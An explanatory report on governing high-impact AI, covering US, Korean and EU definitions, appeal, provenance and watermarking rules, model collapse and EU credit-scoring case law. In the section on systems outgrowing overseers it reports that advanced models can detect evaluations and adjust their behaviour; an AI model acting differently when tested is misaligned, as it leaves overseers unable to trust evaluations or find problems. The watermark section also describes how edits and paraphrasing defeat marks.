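# Governance principles for high-impact AI: provenance, appeal, uncertainty disclosure, limits on recursion and interruptibility

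## What the principles ask for and why

High-impact AI is AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or livelihood, or which can itself cause large-scale harm. Examples include a model that scores loan applications and an autonomous program with access to a power grid. Proposals for governing such systems repeatedly call for five things. People should be able to trace where an output came from (provenance), challenge a decision (appeal) and learn how uncertain an output is (uncertainty disclosure). Those in charge should limit how far AI feeds back into AI (limits on recursion) and be able to stop a running system (interruptibility). Welfare offices heard appeals long before they had computers, and factory machines have had stop buttons for generations, but limits on recursion are much newer.

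### Which systems count

The United States, South Korea and the European Union each have an official category of this kind, and they draw it differently.

The American definition of high-impact AI binds only federal agencies. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, set it out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. This applies even if a human checks the output. Fifteen kinds of use, from medical diagnosis to bail assessments, are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who thinks a particular use is not must put that in writing. According to Brookings'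 *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category merges two from the Biden years, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

M-25-21 already contains two of the five principles. Agencies must offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and must provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, when practicable. An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact system that falls short of the minimum practices. But the exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or get in the way of critical operations, and limited pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. A footnote states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who never gets an appeal could not rely on it in court.

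Under South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, a system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and if its use also falls in a listed area (Future of Privacy Forum, *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table*, 2025). Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists ten areas: energy, nuclear power, transport, drinking water, healthcare, education, public services, recruitment, loan decisions and criminal investigations. The list's final clause lets the government add others by presidential decree, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Critics find the category vague. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* says the draft decree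 essentially leaves the science ministry to decide which systems qualify. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "high-risk" instead. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarizes the category as including systems for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The Act provides for a stop function and a right to an explanation, but amendments have delayed the duties for many of these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

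All three categories depend on what people use a system for. That works well for loan scoring but badly for a coding program running unchecked in a company's network, which can do a great deal of damage without making decisions such as who gets a loan. The definition at the top therefore also includes systems that can cause large-scale harm themselves. The EU partly covers these systems through separate provisions for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

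### The five principles

Provenance means a checkable record of who or what made an output, and from which sources or inputs. Suppose a letting agency vets tenants with AI, and the report on one applicant mentions an eviction. If the report cites the court record for it, the applicant can show that the eviction belongs to someone else with the same name.

Appeal means that the person affected can get a second decision from someone with the power to change the first. For example, if a camera system fines a driver for parking without a permit, she can send in a photograph of the permit and a clerk can cancel the fine. Contestability is broader and requires that the driver can, in practice, understand the decision, challenge it and have it corrected. If the clerk never opens her letter, she has a formal right to appeal, but the decision is not contestable.

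Uncertainty disclosure means telling users how likely an output is to be wrong. Weather forecasters do this when they give a 70% chance of rain. Anyone can check whether their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the results: it should rain on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance. A system can also abstain when its confidence is too low, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. For example, a cheque-reading machine abstains when it sets aside an illegible cheque for the cashier.

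Recursion is one word for three different things:

- **Models building successors.** In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. One possible limit is a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.
- **Agents starting agents.** An agent is an AI system that plans and acts on its own through software tools. Ask one to organise a family holiday and it may start a second agent for flights and a third for hotels, each of which starts more, until somebody notices the bill. A run limit caps how many agents a run may start, how deep they may nest, how long they may run or what they may spend.
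- **Models learning from model output.** Developers can train a new model on text that older models wrote, so that a mistake by an old model becomes training material for the new one. Run limits do nothing about this. Provenance records help, because developers can then tell machine-written text from the rest.

Interruptibility means that authorised people can pause, redirect or stop a running system without the system preventing it. The red stop button on an escalator is an everyday example. Stop authority is the legal or institutional power to order a halt, and who holds it depends on the system. Any passenger can stop an escalator, but it takes an aviation regulator to ground a whole type of aircraft. Stopping is not always enough, because the halted system also needs to be in a safe state, where it does no further harm and causes none by having stopped. A lift that halts between two floors,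 for example, is not in a safe state.

### Three grounds for them

The legal argument is due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided whether the government could cut off a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure along with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would add little, and that he could get back pay if he won later. Six years earlier, the Court had required a prior hearing for people on welfare, who might have nothing to live on while they waited.

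The balance is easier to handle as a rough inequality, though the Court never wrote it as one. An extra safeguard is worth having when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is how much the safeguard lowers the probability of a wrong decision, L is the loss to a person on the wrong end of one, and C is the safeguard's cost per case. Some losses resist pricing, so nobody should expect a number to come out. But the inequality does show how the principles support one another. If a benefits system flags its own doubtful cases, and the flags are well calibrated, the agency can spend its hearings where Δp is largest. Uncertainty disclosure makes appeals cheaper.

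Some legal scholars think accuracy is not enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the law professor Danielle Citron, who called in 2008 for a "technological due process" for automated decisions, and on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them. Abiri argues that even a correct decision looks arbitrary without reasons people can follow. Where a detailed explanation of every output is infeasible, he would accept published principles for the whole system, short reason letters in plain language and a predictable way to have decisions reviewed. Because he defines legitimacy by what the governed believe, a procedure that reassured people but changed nothing might count as legitimate. His insistence on remedies that fix both outcomes and rules partly addresses this problem.

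The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different justification, based on non-domination. He argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used, as with a slave whose master is kind. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses this idea to test AI governance by asking whether the people affected can actually challenge, review and override the decisions made about them.

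If a system never errs, Δp is zero, so the *Mathews* test would not justify the expense of an appeal. Pettit's argument would still support one, because without it the applicants the system refuses would live under a power they could not contest. His argument also applies to private companies, which American due process mostly does not cover. But it complicates interruptibility, because whoever can switch off a service that millions of people rely on has power over them, and they may want a way to contest how that power is used.

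Any decision-maker may be wrong, so there should be ways to find and correct mistakes. This argument does not depend on a theory of rights, and it becomes stronger as machines take on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). Software can also repeat the same error in every office that uses it, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people on her own list. Appeals reveal such an error, provenance helps locate it, and halting the system keeps it from spreading. When the damage cannot be undone, later correction does little good, so stopping early matters more.

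### Objections

Safeguards cost money and take time, and the delay burdens the people waiting as well as the office. Sometimes delay defeats the purpose, as in Vought's example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for human approval. This objection is sound as a point about C in the inequality above, and it bears on how much procedure each kind of decision deserves, but it is a weak reason to have none.

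People who learn the rules can also game them. If a bank reveals that its model favours customers with several open accounts, customers will open more accounts, and the number of accounts will become a less reliable signal. The risk depends on what the bank reveals. Someone who learns that missed payments lower her score and then pays on time is not gaming the model. The objection applies mainly to publishing a model's full workings. Telling one applicant why she was refused, so that she can point out a mistake, reveals much less.

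Another worry is that appeals make an accurate system worse, because the people who hear them are less accurate than the machine. Suppose a system issues 1,000 refusals, 20 of them wrong, and human reviewers err in 10% of the cases they see, whether the refusal was right or wrong. If the 20 wrongly refused people appeal along with 80 others, about 10 of those 100 cases end up wrong, down from 20. If 380 others appeal instead of 80, about 40 end up wrong. If both kinds of error count equally, appeals help only when the share of wrong decisions among the appealed ones exceeds the reviewers' error rate. The result therefore depends a good deal on who appeals, and applicants who know the reasons for a refusal can better judge whether they have a case. The assumption that reviewers are less accurate than the machine also needs checking. In research that Rost cites, COMPAS, a program that American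 courts consult in sentencing, did only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending.

Disclosure may go unread. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see repeated confirmation prompts start approving them without looking. But it also cites a measurement by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users both approved actions automatically more often and interrupted agents more often. Their attention seems to have moved from granting permission to stepping in. A disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. Reporters at ProPublica, for example, documented the racial disparities in COMPAS's false alarms, which few defendants could have done themselves.

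### When systems outgrow their overseers

Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of advanced AI, argues that disclosure can fail diligent readers as well as busy ones. He compared six arrangements, ordered roughly by how far the AI surpasses the people overseeing it, and found a different kind of opacity in each.

Sentencing software is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and a legislature can fix this by requiring disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review any one of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorised, but the total strains its staff. In the EU, standards bodies somewhat removed from voters turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications. Nuclear inspection, a popular model for AI treaties, relies on counting centrifuges, but inspectors cannot count AI capabilities, because a test can show that a model has a capability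 but cannot prove that it lacks one. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, including systems that can detect an evaluation with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour. Under their voluntary commitments, the leading AI companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results, so there is no outside overseer to receive disclosures.

Rost separates the last two cases from the earlier ones. In the earlier cases, the governed party is passive, and changing the information or the institutions changes what overseers can see. In the last two, the governed party either adapts to scrutiny or controls it. The division is less clean than he suggests, since his own summary table also marks disclosure as insufficient in the nuclear case, where the governed party does not adapt to scrutiny.

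The gap affects the five principles unevenly. Provenance records and confidence statements are forms of disclosure, so they weaken as the gap grows. Appeal weakens too, because people have to understand a decision before they can contest it. But a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works inside, and Rost accordingly finds that the power to correct or halt AI depends more on institutional design than on how capable the AI is. Rost rates the FDA "strong" because it can recall devices, and the British institute "failing" because it cannot block a release. Still, a regulator needs a reason to order a shutdown, and evidence of a problem may never appear if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

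Rost acknowledges that six cases can support only limited conclusions. He assigned the ratings alone. Out of six dimensions, he rated three as strained or failing for sentencing, one for the FDA, three for the EU, four for the British institute and six for the voluntary commitments, so the count does not rise steadily. The last case also pairs the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, and he offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The finding about models that adjust to tests does not depend on the ratings and deserves the most weight.

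### What the Singapore experts agreed on

The report by Bengio and colleagues gives some idea of which principles experts now support. It came from a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff from leading AI developers and government safety institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents: least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checks that a running agent has not drifted from what its testers approved), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. The contributors call these findings exploratory and acknowledge that there is less agreement about agents than about older areas of AI risk.

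Interruptibility appears by name and in a demanding form. Operators must be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent at any point and reverse what it has done, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. Provenance is split between traceable identity, which lets others establish which agent did what and on whose behalf, and auditability, which lets an investigator reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards. Both concern an agent's conduct more than the origin of a text or picture.

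The report covers the other three principles less fully. It discusses limits on recursion only for agents that start other agents, citing Anthropic's caps on how deep delegation may go and how many agents may run at once under multi-agent stability, and it lists self-improving agents as an open gap. It mentions uncertainty only briefly, as something agents might report to a supervisor. The report has no principle of appeal. The closest is legibility, under which outsiders affected by an agent's decision should get an explanation but have no right to have the decision reconsidered.

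The lack of an appeal in the ten Singapore principles makes sense because they are meant for companies that build, host and run agents, and they treat the person in control as an operator. If an agent that met all ten principles rejected someone's claim, the refusal would be fully logged, but nobody would have a duty to reconsider it. M-25-21 is nearly the opposite. It provides an appeal for the person affected by a decision, but it doesn't limit agents that start other agents or require disclosure of how confident a system is.

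## Marking AI-generated content in the European Union

The Singapore principles largely leave aside the origin of texts and pictures, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers it. The article requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate, and people who publish deepfakes in the course of their work to label them. It addresses only the part of provenance that concerns who or what made an output, not whether a chatbot's citations support its claims or which inputs were behind a decision about a person.

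### The duties and their dates

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that writes copy with it is a deployer.

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as the technology allows. The European Commission (2026) also counts mixed work as synthetic in its July guidelines, so a photograph with an AI-generated background needs a mark. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Chatbot providers must also tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Commission reads that exception narrowly, applying it to a coding assistant for professional developers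 but not to a lifelike robotic pet.

Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A quick spelling and grammar check is not enough to qualify for this exception, according to Hamit (2026) in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*. The disclosure rules are lighter for satire and fiction. For example, a film can disclose its deepfakes in the opening credits.

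These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from systems already on the market. That deadline has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. Hamit reports that nobody has to label older content, that the law does not cover purely personal use, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

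### What signing the code commits a company to

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the detail on marking techniques, which the Act does not prescribe. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 266, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

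Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own text, and the amending regulation states that such codes create no presumption of conformity. The Commission's page therefore overstates the code's legal effect when it offers signatories a "legally certain pathway" to proving compliance. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that companies that do not follow the code have to show that their own methods meet the Act's requirements.

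For most pictures, recordings and videos, providers who sign must apply both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is yet good enough. They must also give the public a way to check for these marks, normally for free, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. Providers may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to vetted experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers. At present, a reader might have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories must fix this by 2 February 2027, for example with a shared detector or a public signal in the content that points to the right one.

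Deployers who sign must use an icon containing the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, and place it where people notice it without clicking. Audio deepfakes need a short spoken disclaimer. Videos need the icon at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, since many viewers tune in late or see only a clip.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The code does not name a standard for signing it, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, interprets its passages on provenance as referring to C2PA. This is the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and many companies present it to users as Content Credentials. For an AI-generated picture, it works like this:

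1. The software writes a set of statements, for example that an AI model made the picture, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the record itself. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It bundles the hash with the statements and signs the bundle with the company's private key. A certificate links that key to the company.
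4. Anyone who receives the file can compute the hash again, compare it with the signed one, and check the signature with the company's public key.

If a newspaper crops the picture, the new file's hash no longer matches the signed one, so the old record can't verify the cropped version. Editing software that supports C2PA adds a second record with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the first record as the history of the original picture, which C2PA calls an ingredient. Other software may leave the old record in place, where it fails the check, or remove it.

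A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. Somebody could display a fake on a good screen, photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures, and get a valid record of a real photograph. Most people who want to hide a picture's origin will not go to such trouble, because a screenshot removes the metadata in a second. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a person made the picture.

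### Watermarks and logs

Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry metadata, so for plain text the code relies on watermarks alone. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can recreate the division at every position and count the green tokens.

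In text without the watermark, about half the tokens will be green by chance. If G of the T tokens are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. In a 200-token text with 130 green tokens, z is about 4.2. If the tokens are independent, only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would score that high. A 50-token text with 33 green tokens has almost the same share of greens, but about one unmarked text in 60 would match it. Short texts contain too little evidence, and the code exempts anything under 200 tokens.

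Editing the text can remove the mark. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens, about half of the replacements will be green by chance, so the expected count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1, which is too low to support an accusation. A paraphrase by another model can weaken the mark further. The method also works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in a famous quotation. Experts reject the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

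Pictures offer more room for a watermark. In a classic scheme, the key generates a random pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel, and the software brightens or darkens each pixel very slightly to match. The detector multiplies the pixels by the pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the products mostly cancel out, while in a marked one the small changes all add in the same direction. Over a million pixels, the signal grows a million-fold and the random noise only about a thousand-fold. Recompressing the picture does limited harm to the watermark, but cropping or rotating it shifts the pixels out of line with the pattern, so the detector must find the alignment again. Newer systems train neural networks to make watermarks that survive such changes, and signatories of the code must test whether their watermarks survive them, along with printing and rescanning.

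A strong watermark signal means the content very probably went through a system with the right key. But anyone who steals the key or copies the mark can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Users who download a model and run it themselves can also often delete the watermarking step from the software. The code of practice encourages developers to build watermarks into the model itself, which makes them harder to remove, but does not require it.

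Providers can also log each output, as a full copy or a compact fingerprint, and check content against the log when somebody asks about it. The log is stored separately from the file, so users cannot strip it out. But rewording defeats an exact match, and outputs can no longer be checked once the provider deletes the log. A match can also mislead. If a student pastes in her own essay and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the log will contain her essay as an AI output. The code treats logging as optional and does not accept it as the only safeguard.

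### How far to trust a flag

Some detectors look for traces of AI generation and do not need a mark. Suppose one catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones, and a website runs it on 10,000 items, of which 5% are AI-made. It would flag 475 of the 500 AI-made items and 95 of the 9,500 human-made ones, so 475 of its 570 flags, or five out of six, would be correct.

A detector whose flags are correct five times in six is very good for choosing which posts a moderator should look at first, but not for punishing students, since one in six of the accused would be innocent. If only 1% of items were AI-made, the same detector's flags would be wrong about as often as right, with 95 correct flags and 99 false ones in 10,000 items. The false-alarm rate and the share of AI-made items therefore matter at least as much as the detection rate, and a company that advertises only "95%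 detection" leaves both out. Bontcheva and colleagues judged detectors of this kind too immature to meet the Act's requirements. The code makes signatories measure error rates for the required marks but sets no maximum.

### What platforms pass on

Most people see AI-generated pictures on social media, not directly from the company whose model made them. A platform that merely hosts a picture is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that generated it, and the code only encourages platforms that have signed it to preserve metadata.

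Labelling by platforms looks like the weakest part of the system. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a notice in the video's description. The test used a single video and predates the new duties, so it cannot show how platforms behave now. Hamit reports that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many AI-made videos went untagged.

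### What labels do to belief

The Commission's AI Office tested designs with people in several countries before choosing the EU icon. Versions with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, though a label that is easy to notice can still have the wrong effect.

In two experiments published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi asked 4,976 people in the United States and Britain to rate headlines, some of which were labelled "AI-generated". The label made people less inclined to believe and share a headline, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers thus treated a statement about origin as a mild warning about accuracy, which is a problem for honest publishers because accurate AI-written news loses credibility too.

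Labels seem to do less to reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not significantly reduce the shift. The two results are compatible, since people can doubt a bare headline because of its source and still find an argument convincing on its merits.

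The effect on unlabelled content may matter more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed headlines to more than 5,000 people and put fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false ones. Participants judged the remaining false headlines to be more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. Those warnings concerned truth, not AI, so the result applies to AI labels only by analogy. But it is plausible that wider labelling could similarly make unlabelled fakes more convincing. This would help the people who cause the most trouble, since fraudsters will use unmarked models or strip the marks.

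### Training on machine-made text

Marks also help developers recognise machine-made text in the training data they collect from the web. Training on such text can degrade a model, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse" and found it was much milder when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

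Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), asked what happens if developers add machine-made data to the real data instead of replacing it. A toy example shows why this helps. Suppose the first model estimates people's average height from 1,000 real measurements, and its estimate has an error variance of v. It then generates 1,000 artificial measurements centred on its own estimate. If each new model learns only from the latest artificial batch, every generation adds another v, and after ten generations the variance is 10v. If all earlier batches stay in the pool, the nth generation's new error makes up only one nth of the average, so it adds just v/n². The total is

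v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression and found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models.

This rules out the most dramatic version of the worry, as long as developers keep their old data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Marks let developers choose which synthetic text to discard. Most would not want to discard all of it, because they also train deliberately on synthetic text that they have checked for quality. Marks help less with short posts, which the code exempts, and with the years of unmarked output already on the web.

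### Privacy, anonymity and truth

A signed record can reveal more than the use of AI. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, objected that the draft code's passage on signed metadata contained no privacy safeguards. It argued that general data-protection law would not be enough because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such records. The objection seems to have had some effect. The final code encourages providers to record more than the fact that AI was involved, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to include such information, the code recommends storing it separately.

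Anonymous speech raises a related concern. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because authors may fear retaliation. A dissident who fears retaliation might use AI to disguise her writing style. European law exempts her from labelling the text if her use is purely personal, but the text will still carry a mark because the law requires the AI provider to add one.

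The mark need only identify the text as AI-generated, and none of the details that the code recommends recording names the user. However, a provider could make a watermark encode an account number as easily as a yes-or-no signal, and a log could lead an investigator to the account behind a dissident's leaflet. The code limits logging to outputs, gives users control over what the provider stores, and requires the provider to delete the log once it has served its purpose. These limits apply only to companies that have signed the code, so the dissident still has to trust her provider.

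The last objection is that knowing the origin of content does not show whether it is true. The rules may require a label on an accurate flood warning written by AI but not on a lie typed by a person. A genuine photograph of an old riot, reposted as today's news, would pass every technical check. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this and state that labels are not meant to show whether content is trustworthy. Provenance still helps someone check a claim, because it shows whom to ask and whether a file has changed since its maker signed it. But the labels do not track origin consistently. A newspaper may publish an AI-written article without one if an editor has properly reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility, so a missing label does not show that a person wrote the article.

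## Explaining and contesting credit scores in Europe

A woman who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data-protection law that has applied since 2018. The labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act do not help her. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

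It was long unclear whether this covered credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, because a credit agency calculates the score but a bank decides whether to lend.

### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

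A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

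The CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR can cover credit scoring like SCHUFA's. The article applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

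Calling a probability a decision is a stretch, but counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would have been worse. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

The ruling made scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute provided one. It did not get OQ her loan. It also did not define how heavily a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Scoring is clearly covered if the bank rejects nearly everyone with a low score, but may not be if the bank overrules the score for every third applicant. The same SCHUFA score could therefore count as a decision when sent to one bank and only as information when sent to another.

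### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which did not match the assessment that led to the refusal.

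An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In the expert's view, the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

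The CJEU found a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty. The court in Vienna could, however, accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it disclosed, it must explain the difference.

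An agency can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of comparison scores. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. CK may still never see the formula, but the authority or court can check it for her.

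### How the GDPR and the AI Act fit together

Under the GDPR, people can ask whoever controls an automated decision about them for an explanation and then contest the outcome. Since the SCHUFA ruling, that can be the credit agency as well as the lender. The main decisions these rights don't cover are those in which a person plays a real part and does not rely heavily on a score. The remedy may also not give applicants what they want, since the agency can correct a score but cannot make a bank lend.

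Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring but not fraud detection. An applicant who believes that a credit decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the lender, as the system's deployer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give her a right to have the decision reconsidered, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. Some simple scorecards may not be covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

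Recent amendments did not change the wording of either article. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III for these systems, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

But the right may have little effect yet. The postponed sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before December 2027. They also contain the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved. The Act will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design then changes significantly, so a private lender could keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

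Lenders may also not know enough to answer applicants. The company that built the system does not have to respond to applicants, but its instructions for use must give the lender the information it needs, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. That duty has also been postponed. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe how the problem grows when the builder has bought a general-purpose model from another firm. They studied hiring, but a lender using such a system would have the same difficulty.

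Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed wording that would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Two parliamentary committees were responsible for the proposal in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit may give loan applicants their most useful right. It entitles them to an explanation and a review by the lender whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. National rules implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

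### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender calculates a score

S = 50 + 10I − 3D − 2Q − 8B

and grants the loan if S is at least 50. I is the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, D is her existing debt in thousands, and Q is the number of loan quotes she requested in the past year. B is 1 if she was born abroad and 0 otherwise. An applicant born abroad earns €3,000 a month, has €10,000 of debt on file and requested two quotes. Her score is 50 + 30 − 30 − 4 − 8 = 38, so the lender refuses.

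The refusal has three faults. The recorded debt includes €5,000 that the applicant has already repaid, and with the correct figure she would have scored 53 and got the loan. The deduction for her birthplace is very likely unlawful discrimination. The deduction for quotes may be lawful, but it is a bad rule because it penalises people for comparing prices.

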